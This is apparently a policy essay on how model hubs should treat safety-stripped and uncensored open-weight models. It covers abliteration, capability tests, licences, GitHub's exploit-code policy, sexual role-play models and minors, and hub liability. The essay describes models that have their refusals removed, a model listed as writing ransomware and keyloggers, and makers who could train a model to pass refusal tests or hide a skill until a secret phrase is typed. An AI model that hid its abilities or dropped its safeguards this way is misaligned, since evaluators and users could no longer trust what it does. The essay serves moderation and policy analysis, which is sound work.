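Signalled intent covers much more evidence than stated use does. Hugging Face told users in 2023 that it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. GPT-4chan would have failed on all of these, whatever use its page stated. Neighbouring files can also be a signal. Transformer found a video model on Hugging Face that didn't mention pornography in its filename but was in a folder with many other models clearly intended for making it.

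The dealignai page shows how mixed the signals can be. It restricts the model to authorised work, yet lists keyloggers, ransomware and other malicious programs that the model has written. But nothing else on the page suggests that anyone made the model better at hacking. According to dealignai, it is GLM-5.3 with the refusals edited out and no further training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 85.58% to 84.11%. On the computer security questions it fell from 94.4% to 88.9%, a difference of one question out of 18. On a general set of 156 harmful requests, the model refused none when allowed to reason at length. With reasoning turned off it refused eight, most of them about copyright.

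So the model is a general stripped model with a hacker's label, much like the case in the third row of the table. The uploader also offers it under a second name that includes "uncensored" but doesn't mention security. A hub that acted on signalled intent would have to connect the two pages and treat them alike. It could do this by comparing the files' hashes if the copies were identical.

Stokel-Walker thinks abliteration doesn't necessarily signal a bad purpose. It removes nearly all of a model's refusals at once, including the needless ones, so its use reveals very little about which refusals bothered the maker. By contrast, the subjects Perplexity chose for R1 1776 show a moderator what the company wanted.

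Moderators would also have to guess less often if the hub published the signals it relied on. It could base them on the US law on tools for breaking copy protection, which was at issue in *Corley*. That law bans a tool if its maker designed it mainly to break copy protection, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that purpose. An ordinary computer can also break copy protection, but it passes all three tests because people use it for so many other things. By the same reasoning, a general stripped model would probably pass, a fine-tune useful only for writing exploits would fail, and the renamed model would fail because of its marketing.

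Uploaders can respond to a rule like this by giving moderators less to look at. 404 Media found that the people who moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face had already done this by keeping the descriptions and sample pictures on another site. To find that material, moderators would have to follow links from outside, which takes time, and anybody could put up a page elsewhere that made an innocent uploader look bad.

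How people use a model may also have little to do with what its maker intended. Venice.ai commissioned its Dolphin model for a general chatbot service. Among the 77 GitHub projects that connect to Venice or use that model, 10a Labs found at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Nobody could reasonably have predicted that particular project from Venice's model page.

Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub can wait to act until it learns that people are misusing a model, and GitHub's rule on exploit code similarly depends on whether there is an active attack. Waiting is fair to model makers, but evidence of misuse seldom reaches the hub when people run the model privately, and removal is least effective once a model has been available long enough to have a record of misuse.

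### Going by capability

If the danger is a model's capability, it seems odd to remove a stripped copy and keep the original. Abliteration adds no ability, and dealignai's figures suggest that the copy is, if anything, very slightly worse.

A hub that took this seriously could remove GLM-5.3 and every other open-weight model that is good at hacking. But in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's own site, Boudier (2026) tells security teams to keep that sort of model ready. Or the hub could conclude, as advocates of stripped models would like, that if the stock model is acceptable, so are all its derivatives.

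The best reply is that refusals protect people from unskilled users, even though skilled ones can get past them. Child-resistant pill bottles are similarly useful, although adults can open them. If someone makes a malicious request and gives up when the model refuses, the refusal has stopped them, and a hub that offers the stripped version removes that protection.

This reply has weakened as free tools have made stripping easier. It also works better for some models than others. Small models are easy to run at home but aren't very good at hacking, so a novice gains little from a stripped one. GLM-5.3 is good at hacking but needs data-centre hardware, so a novice is more likely to use it through a website that runs it. Refusals probably matter most for models between these extremes, though the extremes are shifting as small models improve.

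The reply does show that "capability" can mean several things. A tester could measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, what it will do when asked plainly, or what it can do that the unmodified model can't. These tests give different results for the same six models.

| Model | Able to hack, with refusals out of the way | Helps when asked plainly | More able than the stock model |
|---|---|---|---|
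| Stock model | Yes | Rarely | No |
| General stripped model | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same weights, renamed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled fine-tune on exploit data | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the training worked |
| Model stripped of state censorship | Yes | Rarely, if the other refusals survived | No |
| Adult role-play model | Yes | Depends on the training | No |

Asking the model plainly gives the most sensible results. This test treats the two identical files alike, separates them from the stock model, and lets through a model that has lost only its political refusals, which is close to what Arditi wants. Comparing a derivative with its stock version catches the exploit fine-tune, which the other two rules are likely to miss. A hub could use both tests and consider raw ability only when deciding which model families are capable enough to test.

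Such tests would overstate the help users get if they only counted refusals, because a model can respond without giving a usable answer. Audnai reports that its surviving model refused 7.5% of requests but gave complete, usable answers to only 82.5%, apparently on a set of just 40. A plain-request test would also catch models that never had any safety training, including the unmodified Mistral model that many people build on. Including them would be consistent, since an unskilled user would get the same help whether someone removed a model's refusals or never added them, but the ban would be broader than most critics of stripped models have asked for.

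A maker could also cheat by training a model to refuse well-known test questions and answer everything else, or to hide its skill until the user typed a secret phrase. Comparing a large model with the stock version is expensive, because someone has to run both through long hacking exercises. The results may also be unreliable, since testers measuring GLM-5.3's ability have got very different scores. With three million models on the site, Hugging Face could only run the comparison on the few derivatives of the strongest families that it had some other reason to suspect.

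Hugging Face's clause on child abuse and pro-terror material is already close to a capability rule. As ConductAtlas describes it, the clause covers anything that "could be used" to generate such material, which, taken literally, includes almost every general-purpose model. But Hugging Face asks uploaders to take precautions and doesn't ban the models. A rule based on what people could do with a model is likely to be workable only in that form.

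A hub can also defend keeping stock GLM-5.3 and removing a stripped copy without claiming that the stock model is less capable. Removing the stock model would take it away from everyone who uses it for ordinary work. Legitimate users lose less when a stripped copy is removed, because the stock version still does most of what they need. This difference in benefit may be a better reason to treat the two models differently than the difference in danger.

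### Going by the base model's licence

A hub could ask whether a derivative breaks the licence of the model it came from, instead of judging the danger itself. Programmers have long put rules of conduct into licences. Gorwa and Veale mention one that requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and others that rule out military use. Hugging Face has promoted Open Responsible AI Licenses, which restrict how people may use a model, for projects such as BLOOM and BigCode.

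Google's terms for Gemma 3, an open-weight family from 2025, include a prohibited use policy, and anyone who passes on an altered version has to pass on the restrictions too. The policy forbids malicious activities, sexual chatbots and attempts to get around safety filters. An abliterated Gemma 3 looks like such an attempt, although its maker could argue that a refusal trained into the weights isn't a filter. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 is more direct and forbids removing safety measures.

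If the six models in the table had started from Gemma 3, a hub would probably have to remove the stripped model, whatever its name, and the role-play model. If they had started from a Qwen3 model, all six could stay, because Alibaba released those models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no rules about conduct. The outcome depends on the developer's choice of licence, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, so a hub that relied on licences would have a reason to remove an abliterated Gemma 3 but not an abliterated Gemma 4, even though Gemma 4 is the better model.

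This would affect only some of the uncensored repositories 10a Labs found. Roughly a tenth are based on Gemma models, about 30% on Llama and about another 30% on Qwen. Makers who lost their Gemma and Llama derivatives could still use Qwen, and some would just leave the base model's name off the page.

Licences have the advantage that the rule exists before a dispute starts, the developer has agreed to it, and the uploader had a chance to read it. A developer can also complain on its own behalf, as Meta seems to have done with the Heretic project. But it is unclear how far a licence binds someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to it, partly because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights.

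The most serious objection to moderating through licences is that developers write the rules the hub enforces. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which let Perplexity change the model's answers about Taiwan. If the licence had forbidden changes to political answers, Hugging Face would have been enforcing Chinese censorship by applying it. Something like this may have happened on a small scale with the singing Xi Jinping models, where Hugging Face cited another project's ban on political uses. Gorwa and Veale describe moderation through licences as creative but potentially unsustainable. "Creative" seems generous, since a developer can put almost anything in a licence. A hub that uses licences at all should probably enforce only the restrictions it would be willing to adopt as its own rules.

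### Responses short of removal

A hub can restrict a model without deleting it. Hugging Face criticised the "all-or-nothing" view of open releases in 2023, and its policy already allows for unranking and other milder measures. Their main advantage is that mistakes do less harm. Wrongly removing a model takes it away from everybody, while wrongly keeping it off the trending list loses its maker some visitors. So a hub can reasonably unrank a model on evidence that would be much too weak to justify removal.

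Unranking suits general stripped models fairly well. It mostly affects people who browse, including the curious novices who account for a good part of any harm that hosting adds. A researcher with a link would hardly notice. But if a search for "abliterated" still brings up thousands of models, someone who has learned the word doesn't need the trending list, so a hub that wanted to make a difference would have to change its search results as well.

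Warning labels seem to achieve less. Hugging Face employees can propose one, as no-mad did for an adult model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, but under the procedure Hugging Face described in 2023, the label appears only after the model's owner accepts the change. A warning helps people who might open a pornographic page by accident, but for people looking for a hacking model, it mostly confirms that they have found one.

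The hub can also ask the uploader to change the model's page. For the October model this would have been the worst choice, because Audnai could have removed the violation by deleting three words from the title, leaving the same weights up with less information about them. Editing the page is a proportionate remedy when the wording is the whole problem, but a hub worried about what people will do with the file has to restrict the file.

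Audnai's surviving model was gated, although it isn't clear whether Hugging Face asked for this or Audnai chose it. An uploader who controls access may approve everyone or sell access, and Audnai advertises a paid service on the same page. For gating to work as a safeguard, the hub would have to control access itself, as Hugging Face briefly did for GPT-4chan, and decide what applicants must show.

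A hub that gates a model would also have to gate the compressed copies on other people's accounts, because a gate on the original doesn't cover them. Those copies are the ones that run on ordinary computers, so gating only the original will mostly inconvenience researchers who want the exact file.

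## What did GitHub's 2021 dispute over exploit code settle?

The dispute settled that researchers may post exploits on GitHub, and that GitHub restricts a particular copy only when attackers are using it through the site on a large scale. Model hubs could copy much of this procedure, and the case somewhat supports leaving dual-use material up unless there is evidence of abuse. But it doesn't settle what to do about general-purpose safety-stripped models, which stay useful for longer than exploits and can do more kinds of harm, while defenders learn less from them.

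### The ProxyLogon removal

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was breaking into Exchange, its email server software, through four zero-days (flaws that had no fix when the attacks began). Researchers called the flaws ProxyLogon. Microsoft issued fixes that week, but many companies were slow to install them, and other hacking groups joined the attacks. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), a copy of an Ars Technica report, cites an estimate that 125,000 servers still lacked the fixes a week later.

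On 10 March Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept on GitHub, with code showing how to exploit two of the four flaws in combination. Vice reported that GitHub took it down within hours. Jang had left errors in the code, which he said was "just for trolling the reader" (Malwarebytes, 2021), but three other researchers found that it worked after some adjustments.

GitHub said it removed the code because it was for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". Critics suspected another reason, because Microsoft owns GitHub and the code attacked a Microsoft product. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security company TrustedSec, called the removal "huge" and pointed out that Microsoft had already fixed the flaws. Some researchers said GitHub left up similar code for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, replied that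 he had seen GitHub remove such code too, and that more than 50,000 servers were still unprotected. The critics seem to have had no evidence that Microsoft ordered the removal. Jang himself told Vice that the removal was "ok".

Experts also disagreed about whether Jang should have posted the code. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a public exploit can push organisations to install a fix. Other analysts answered that small organisations often can't install one quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary thought researchers should study exploits privately and publish only advice on defence. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, regretted that nobody can share these tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers,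 but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. People who defend stripped models make much the same argument.

### The new policy

Taken literally, GitHub's existing rule banned Metasploit, a popular collection of exploits that both criminals and professional testers use, but GitHub had never enforced it that way. On 29 April the company proposed new wording and asked for comments. Mike Hanley, its chief security officer, explained in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) that GitHub wanted to separate "actively harmful content" from code that researchers had posted for study.

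vollmera (2021) posted the draft for GitHub, and many of the comments on it were hostile. Researchers objected that "active attacks" could cover almost any security tool. One cited mimikatz, a program that has helped expose weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords and that "basically every attacker" uses. Another said that hackers' software already downloaded the commenter's code automatically, so the commenter would break the rule without doing anything. The draft also let GitHub restrict an exploit that still posed a risk while developers worked on a fix. One commenter predicted that companies would use this clause to get rid of exploits that hurt their reputation.

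Hanley replied that GitHub did not want to "adjudicate intent" and wanted a narrower rule than the old one. The company revised the draft twice in May and adopted it on 4 June.

| | Old rule | April draft | Rule adopted in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | Content that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits" | Malware or exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm" | Use of GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm" |
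| Security research | No exception in that clause | Welcome, but GitHub could restrict an exploit that still posed a risk | Explicitly allowed if dual-use |
| Appeals | Existed, but not in the published guidelines | Added to the general guidelines | Written into the rule on exploits |

Several early critics welcomed the result. The security company Tenable had argued in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the March removal kept the code from defenders while attackers went on breaking into servers. In its comment on the draft, Tenable asked GitHub to drop all restrictions on dual-use content, but GitHub kept some.

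The wording in force in July 2026 has the same structure. GitHub bans people from using the site to deliver malware or run attacks if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse. It defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service (flooding a system so that nobody else can use it) or data loss. GitHub may restrict dual-use content only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when attackers are using the site to distribute an exploit or malware during an attack. Even then it restricts only the copy used in the attack, usually by requiring a login to see it. This interrupts malware that downloads the code automatically, but researchers with accounts can still read it.

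GitHub removes the code only as a last resort, for instance when it is in a gist (a page for sharing short pieces of code), because GitHub can't put gists behind a login. GitHub tries to contact the owner and makes restrictions temporary where it can, and the owner can appeal.

Because Jang's code was in a gist, the new rule would still have let GitHub remove it if attackers had been fetching it from the site. But the company's stated reason was only that attackers were exploiting the flaw, which could have been true even if nobody had downloaded Jang's copy. That reason would probably not have been enough under the new rule.

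### Two cases from 2026

The policy came under strain in spring 2026, when an anonymous researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published exploits for six Windows flaws without giving Microsoft time to fix them. According to CPO Magazine, the researcher claimed to be a former Microsoft employee and said the company had ignored their private reports. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers used three of the flaws after the disclosures, and that GitHub took down the researcher's whole account in May.

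GitHub hadn't given a reason for the ban when Tom's Hardware published *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. Closing an account is far more drastic than putting one file behind a login. The ban didn't necessarily breach the 2021 policy, since GitHub may have relied on a different rule, but it revived the old suspicion. Microsoft complained in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that the disclosures had put customers "at unnecessary risk". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* also quotes Microsoft calling the release of such code "never justifiable". Hanley had written in 2021 that GitHub didn't aim to dictate how researchers disclose flaws.

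Someone then uploaded the exploits to GitLab, a rival site that Microsoft doesn't own, and GitLab blocked the new account too. GitLab had no Windows business to protect, so its decision makes Microsoft's ownership of GitHub a less convincing explanation for GitHub's ban. Tom's Hardware argued that the ban did nothing for security because the code was already available elsewhere.

A month later another anonymous researcher, bikini, used GitHub to publish exploits for at least 15 products without warning their developers. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) reports that attackers were already using at least two of the flaws. The repository is now gone, but it isn't clear whether GitHub or bikini removed it.

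GitHub has left up many applications built on uncensored models, including hundreds that 10a Labs classed as malicious. This is consistent with a rule of presuming good intentions, but perhaps nobody reported the applications.

### How an exploit differs from a stripped model

An exploit becomes much less useful once people install a fix. Jang's code attacked one product and stopped working on each server once its owner updated it. Withholding the code for a few weeks could therefore prevent many break-ins, and GitHub could then restore it at little risk. Nobody can issue a fix that makes a downloaded model refuse harmful requests again. The model will seem less capable as better ones come out, and defenders may repair the flaws it can find, but a hub has no obvious date on which to lift a temporary restriction.

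Metasploit and mimikatz are a better comparison in this respect, because people keep using them for years. Hanley called both "incredibly valuable" tools that GitHub wanted to protect. An advocate of stripped models could fairly say that if GitHub keeps a program that nearly every attacker uses, Hugging Face can keep a model that hardly any criminals are known to have used.

But those programs only help people attack computers, whereas a general-purpose model can also help with scams, harassment or planning violence. GitHub's exception covers only technical harm. If a hub adopted that wording for all its models, the exception wouldn't apply to a model that people were using to make fake sexual images of their classmates. GitHub has other rules for obscene content and sexual exploitation, so it never meant the exploit policy to cover every kind of harm.

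Defenders also learn more from exploits than from stripped models. An exploit shows which part of a program is weak, and defenders can run it to check that a fix works or to learn what an attack looks like in their logs. A commenter on the 2021 draft had seen businesses install a fix sooner because Metasploit included an exploit for the flaw. The closest equivalent for models is the research by Arditi and colleagues that showed how easily refusals can be removed. Developers could learn from that research and try to make their next models more resistant, but they learn very little from each additional abliterated model. A stripped model can help defenders build a filter, but they would be using it as a tool rather than learning from it.

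The two cases are more alike in what happens after a removal. Jang's code stayed available on archive sites, just as removed models turn up on other accounts and hubs. Several commenters warned GitHub that takedowns push exploits into private forums, where defenders are less likely to see them. One asked the company for data showing that removal works, and nobody in the discussion supplied any. Speed matters more for exploits, though, because attackers are racing against the people who install fixes. Most stripped models involve no such race, except perhaps in the first months after the release of an unusually capable one.

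Suspicion about the owner's motives also applies to model hubs, but the incentive may differ. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had an obvious reason to want exploits for its own software removed. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face, gains when people run more models, so critics may be more likely to accuse it of removing too little.

### An "active attack" exception for models

GitHub's exception works when attackers depend on the site during the attack, but a downloaded model runs without the hub. A gang writing scam messages with a stripped model already has the file, so putting the model behind a login would slow down new users without interrupting the attack.

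The exception would make more sense for malware that downloaded a small model from a hub onto every computer it infected. It would also suit Spaces, which run on Hugging Face's own computers. If Hugging Face disabled a Space that people were using to undress others in photographs, those people would need another tool to make more pictures. The company wouldn't need a new exception, because it already bans sexual images made without consent.

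GitHub wrote its rule for code, but the rule also applies to the models GitHub hosts. No other hub seems to have adopted a similar rule. Hugging Face's policy covers content "designed to" gain unauthorised access, whether or not anyone is under attack. Read literally, the policy would ban many exploits that GitHub welcomes. Hugging Face is therefore in roughly the same position as GitHub before 2021, with a broad rule that it enforces only some of the time.

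### What hubs could copy

GitHub's procedure is the easiest part for model hubs to copy. GitHub published a draft, took comments for a month and narrowed the rule in response. Hugging Face, by contrast, improvised its decision on GPT-4chan within days. A hub that wanted its restrictions on stripped models to be temporary would have to set a date for reviewing each one, since no software fix will mark when the restriction should end. The hub could also publish figures on its decisions. GitHub's *Developer policy update* announced data for the whole of 2025 on restrictions, appeals and reinstatements.

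Hubs could also borrow a distinction that GitHub makes between its services. GitHub doesn't treat npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for research, because people mainly use it to install and run code. During the 2021 discussion, a commenter asked about fake packages that researchers upload to show how a program can be tricked into installing the wrong one, and was told that GitHub would remove them to protect users. Ollama's library is more like npm than an archive, because applications can download models from it automatically. A hub could keep a safety-stripped model where researchers can find it but leave it out of a library like Ollama's.

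GitHub's presumption in favour of hosting is harder to apply to model hubs. The company assumes good intentions because it believes that publishing exploits brings "a net benefit to the security community". That reasoning may cover a model made for testing computer systems, but makers advertise far more uncensored models for role-play than for hacking. A hub that wants to presume in favour of hosting uncensored models has to base its case on their value to writers and other adults, and on how little harm most of them do.

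## How should hubs treat sexual role-play models, given the risk to children?

Hubs should remove models trained or advertised to write sexual text about minors, and keep models made for adult fiction. Age checks would do more good on the websites and apps where people chat with role-play models than on a hub's download button. These measures won't stop people from using a general safety-stripped model to write sexual text about minors.

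People often merge three separate worries about sexual role-play models. Minors may use sexual chatbots, adults may use a model to write sexual text about minors, and offenders may use one to groom or blackmail real children. Most of the evidence on all three comes from hosted apps or images, and very little comes from downloadable text models.

### Adult role-play and fiction

In text role-play, the user and the model take turns writing a story, each as a character. The model first gets a description of the characters and the setting, often hundreds of words long. Developers fine-tune models on fiction and role-play so that the models stay in character and write sexually explicit text.

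A user doesn't need one of these fine-tunes, however. 10a Labs found 92 sexual applications on GitHub, 76 for role-play and 16 for storytelling. Some used general-purpose models such as Dolphin, or told users to pick any "uncensored" model from Ollama's library. The projects averaged only 3.7 stars (roughly equivalent to bookmarks), so most seem to be small personal projects. But stars are a poor measure of use, since people may not want to bookmark an erotic chatbot in public.

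Studies of chatbot users give very different impressions of how common sexual role-play is. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chats that users had donated and found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions and "risky and dark" role-play, involving illegal or taboo situations, in 30.7%. *Me and My Bot* (2026) looked at companion forums on Reddit and found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Both results could be right, because a romantic scene needn't be sexual and people may not want to discuss their sexual chats with strangers.

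Erotic fiction about consenting adults is an old and legal genre, and writing it with a model harms nobody. Adults also have a good reason to want their own copy of a model. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, many users felt a loss, and the company later reversed its decision. A downloaded model avoids that risk and is more private, if the user sets it up properly. Adam Dodge, who founded an organisation against technology-enabled abuse, pointed out in WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) that blackmailers could use intimate confessions to a chatbot if they leaked.

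### Minors who use sexual chatbots

Many minors use chatbots, and some use them for sexual role-play. In a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17, Thorn (2026), a child-protection nonprofit, found that 67% had used a chatbot or AI companion. Thorn mainly studied how children seek help after bad experiences online, so this figure covers all kinds of chatbot use, including a lot of homework. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* is more relevant because it recorded what young people typed. Sexual and romantic role-play were among the most common uses and among those that involved the most words.

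*What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts about chatbots by teenagers and parents. Romantic and sexual use was the second most discussed type of use among the teenagers. Of the 996 teenagers' posts that named a platform, 62% named Character.AI, a hosted service. Teenagers who post about chatbots on Reddit aren't typical, but their choice of platform suggests that a ready-made app attracts them more than a model they would have to install.

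It is harder to say how much harm this does. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* describes sexual exploration as normal for teenagers, and some of the sexual conversations it recorded were questions about health. Its concern is that a flattering chatbot may replace contact with other people or teach a teenager that good relationships involve no conflict. Users have also complained of companions drifting into romantic or sexual role-play they hadn't asked for, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026).

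None of these studies counts minors who download a model and run it themselves. A 15-year-old with a good computer could do that, but a child is more likely to use a downloaded model through a website or Telegram bot that someone else runs. Whoever runs the site or bot decides whether to check ages, and the hub has no contact with the child.

### Sexual text about minors

The best evidence about downloadable text models comes from a small study by the security company UpGuard (2025). In March 2025, its researchers found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a free program for using open-weight models. On 117 of them, anyone could read the instructions and messages sent to the model. Most of these 117 were idle or running tests, but three hosted long sexual role-plays, each with a different model.

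Two of the three were busy, so UpGuard recorded their messages once a minute for 24 hours. It collected 952 different messages and sorted them into 108 scenarios by comparing their first 100 characters. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children, some as young as seven.

That is just under 5%, but two servers on one day can't show how common such writing is, and a single user could have been responsible for all five scenarios. UpGuard couldn't tell who ran the servers and didn't establish whether anyone had stripped the models. The study does show that people use downloadable models this way. It also suggests that the models weren't made for it, since the same two servers were running 103 scenarios without children. Whether a scenario involved children depended on its character descriptions. Another leaked description, which WIRED saw, specified that everyone in the story was over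 18.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, has found hosted chatbots that play children and invite users to act out abuse. The IWF fears that these chatbots make abuse seem normal and give offenders an outlet for their sexual thoughts about children (IWF, 2026). But the charity's job is to deal with images, and most of its figures concern them, including 17 reports from one chatbot website in 2025. Neither UpGuard nor the IWF measured whether writing this kind of role-play makes a person more or less likely to abuse a child.

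### Grooming and extortion

There is even less evidence that offenders use downloadable text models to groom or blackmail children. The IWF describes blackmailers who threatened girls with fake nude pictures, and a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting images from children. The blackmailers used image tools, and the IWF doesn't suggest that a model wrote the manual. Its analysts also saw offenders ask ordinary closed chatbots for help installing image generators, while hiding their purpose.

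A text model could plausibly help an offender write to children, and some services reportedly give advice on grooming. But removing sexual role-play models would do little to prevent this, because an offender's first messages may look like friendly conversation, which any stock model will write.

Offenders may still prefer downloaded models for privacy. The IWF found that users of dark web forums mostly avoided making abuse images with Grok, a hosted service, because they thought the risk of arrest was too high. The same reasoning would apply to text, though nobody seems to have shown that it does.

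### The law on written fiction

The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia all ban sexual images of real children, but their laws differ on written sexual stories about fictional children.

American child pornography law covers only visual material. Prosecutors can use obscenity law against a story, but under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973) they have to show, among other things, that it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. They rarely try this with text alone, but in *United States v. Arthur* (2022) a federal appeals court upheld convictions over stories about child sexual abuse on a paid website. Keeping an obscene story at home is legal under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

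In England and Wales, too, the laws on child abuse images don't cover text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. It is an offence to publish such text, or to hold it in order to publish it for gain, though literary merit can be a defence. In 2012 the Court of Appeal ruled that sending obscene text to one person in an online chat can count as publishing. A separate offence covers manuals for abusing children, but the IWF notes that it applies only to the abuse of real children.

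Australian law goes furthest. The federal definition of child abuse material includes text that describes a real or fictional person who is, or appears to be, under 18 in a sexual situation, if reasonable people would find the description offensive. Possessing such text can be a crime. Courts consider literary merit, so a serious novel isn't automatically illegal. Australia's online safety rules can also prohibit text, whether or not a computer generated it, as the regulator, eSafety, explained in letters to GitHub published in its *Log 200 Document Set* (2026).

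So someone who writes such a story with a downloaded model and shows it to nobody probably commits no crime in the United States or England, but may commit one in Australia. A website that sends the story to a customer runs a greater legal risk in all three countries.

A hub offers the same files to users in all these countries. It could block a page in Australia alone, but users can get around such blocks. A single rule for all users would make moderators judge literary value if it followed American law, and would ban some fiction that Americans may legally read if it followed Australian law.

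The hubs have mostly been strict. GitHub's *Child Sexual Exploitation or Abuse* bans depictions of sexualised minors in any form, including "textual fantasies". Hugging Face's ban on sexual content involving minors, as ConductAtlas quotes it, doesn't exempt text either. One country's regulator can also change a hub's rules for everyone. Warnings from eSafety, mainly about images, led Hugging Face to adopt its clause on child abuse material for all account holders.

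These laws and rules are easier to apply to a story than to a model that could write one. But a hub also hosts training examples, sample conversations and character descriptions, which moderators can read and judge like any other post.

### What a hub can do

| Measure | Effect on minors' use | Effect on sexual text about minors | Does it cover a general stripped model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban models trained on or promoted for sexual text about minors | Very little | Removes tools made for it | No |
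| Require adult labels | Warns minors but doesn't stop them | None | Only if the hub labels them all |
| Check age at download | Stops some direct downloads | None for adult users | Only if the hub checks for them all |
| Exclude from search | Fewer minors come across them | Makes specialised models harder to find | Only if the hub hides them all |

The ban restricts legitimate use the least, because writers of adult fiction don't need a model trained on sexual stories about children. GitHub already bans projects that are designed to create this material with language models or that encourage it. Its moderators consider a project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. This is a better test than searching for forbidden words, and model hubs could copy it. It will still miss models whose makers say nothing about the training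 data. People who would have used a banned model can also give the same character description to a general safety-stripped model, much as the users in UpGuard's study seem to have done.

Labeling a model as adult doesn't verify anyone's age, and ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's click-through warning doesn't either. The site's minimum age is 13, according to eSafety, so a 14-year-old can have an account and click past the warning. Adult labels would be more useful if app developers used them to keep adult models out of products for children.

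An age check at download would stop few minors. If it covered only role-play models, a teenager could still download a general safety-stripped model. To prevent this, the hub would have to check ages for about 12,000 repositories of uncensored models and copies, and arguably for stock models that never had safety training. Even then, if one adult downloaded a model and used it to run a chatbot for thousands of people, the hub would have checked only that adult's age. Age checks would also create a record of which adults had downloaded erotic models.

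In Australia, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) requires chatbot services with a high enough risk of generating pornography for children to either check users' ages or prevent the service from generating it. Hubs must set terms, enforce them and give users a way to complain, but the code doesn't require them to check ages. eSafety said this and other codes would start on 9 March 2026.

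The code's exemption makes sense for downloads, but it also covers hubs that let visitors run a model on the site. A teenager using a sexual chatbot in one of Hugging Face's Spaces is in much the same position as one using a companion app. Hugging Face could check ages there without affecting anyone who downloads a file, or it could decline to run sexual chatbots.

Excluding role-play models from search would reduce accidental discovery, but it would also make them harder to find for adults who want them, and general stripped models would still appear in the results. A default filter that adults can switch off would inconvenience them less.

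### An absolute rule, and who it might catch

The case for an absolute ban on sexual content about minors is that a hub gains almost nothing by making exceptions. Moderators wouldn't have to decide whether a story has literary merit or argue with an uploader about a character's age. The rule would also satisfy the strictest of the three countries. The public would probably support it. In a poll published with IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure "uncensored" AI is safe by design. But that question was much broader, and someone who agreed might still object to a ban on erotic novels.

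The objection is that moderators would apply such a rule too widely. Some survivors' memoirs and many serious novels describe sexual abuse in detail. Researchers need examples of grooming to build filters that detect it. Adult characters can look young or have no stated age. A cautious moderator or a keyword filter might remove all of these.

Survivors who want to write about abuse may find an uncensored model useful, because a stock model may refuse to discuss it. None of the research on companion chatbots studied survivors' writing directly, but in a non-sexual example from *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a Character.AI user described replaying situations that had set off mental health episodes, because with an AI "I can't get hurt or hurt anyone else".

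The objection is strong against a rule based on what a model could write, because that rule would remove every general stripped model, including the one a survivor might use. It is much weaker against a rule based on what a model is made for, since a survivor loses nothing when a hub removes a model trained to sexualise children. The rule can ban all such models, and all sexual fantasies about children that people post on the hub, while still allowing testimony. The hub could control access to examples for detecting grooming and grant it to researchers who explain their project. If a moderator mistakes a memoir or novel for abuse material, the uploader should be able to appeal to a person who will read more than the flagged passage.

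## Is a hub liable for the models its users upload?

A hub is usually not liable for a model that somebody else made if it only stores the model. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, blocks most lawsuits against websites over what their users post. In the European Union, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host unless it learns of something illegal and fails to remove it quickly. These rules, which lawyers call safe harbors, protect a hub much less clearly when it runs a model on its own computers. None of the rulings discussed here concerned a company that hosts model weights, so applying them to a hub takes some guesswork.

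### A fraud with a downloaded model

Suppose a man downloads an abliterated model from a hub, runs it at home and uses it to write messages from a fictitious investment adviser. A retired teacher believes them and sends him $40,000. The police can't find him, so she sues the hub. Her chances depend on what the hub did besides host the model.

| What the hub did | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
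| Only stored the file | Section 230 probably blocks the suit | Article 6 probably protects the hub |
| Also ran the model for him | Unsettled, and riskier for the hub | Article 6 may not cover the messages |
| Also put the model on its trending list | Most courts would probably still protect the hub | An automatic ranking doesn't remove the protection |
| Also ignored a warning about the model | Still protected, unless it had promised to act | Protected unless the warning identified something illegal |

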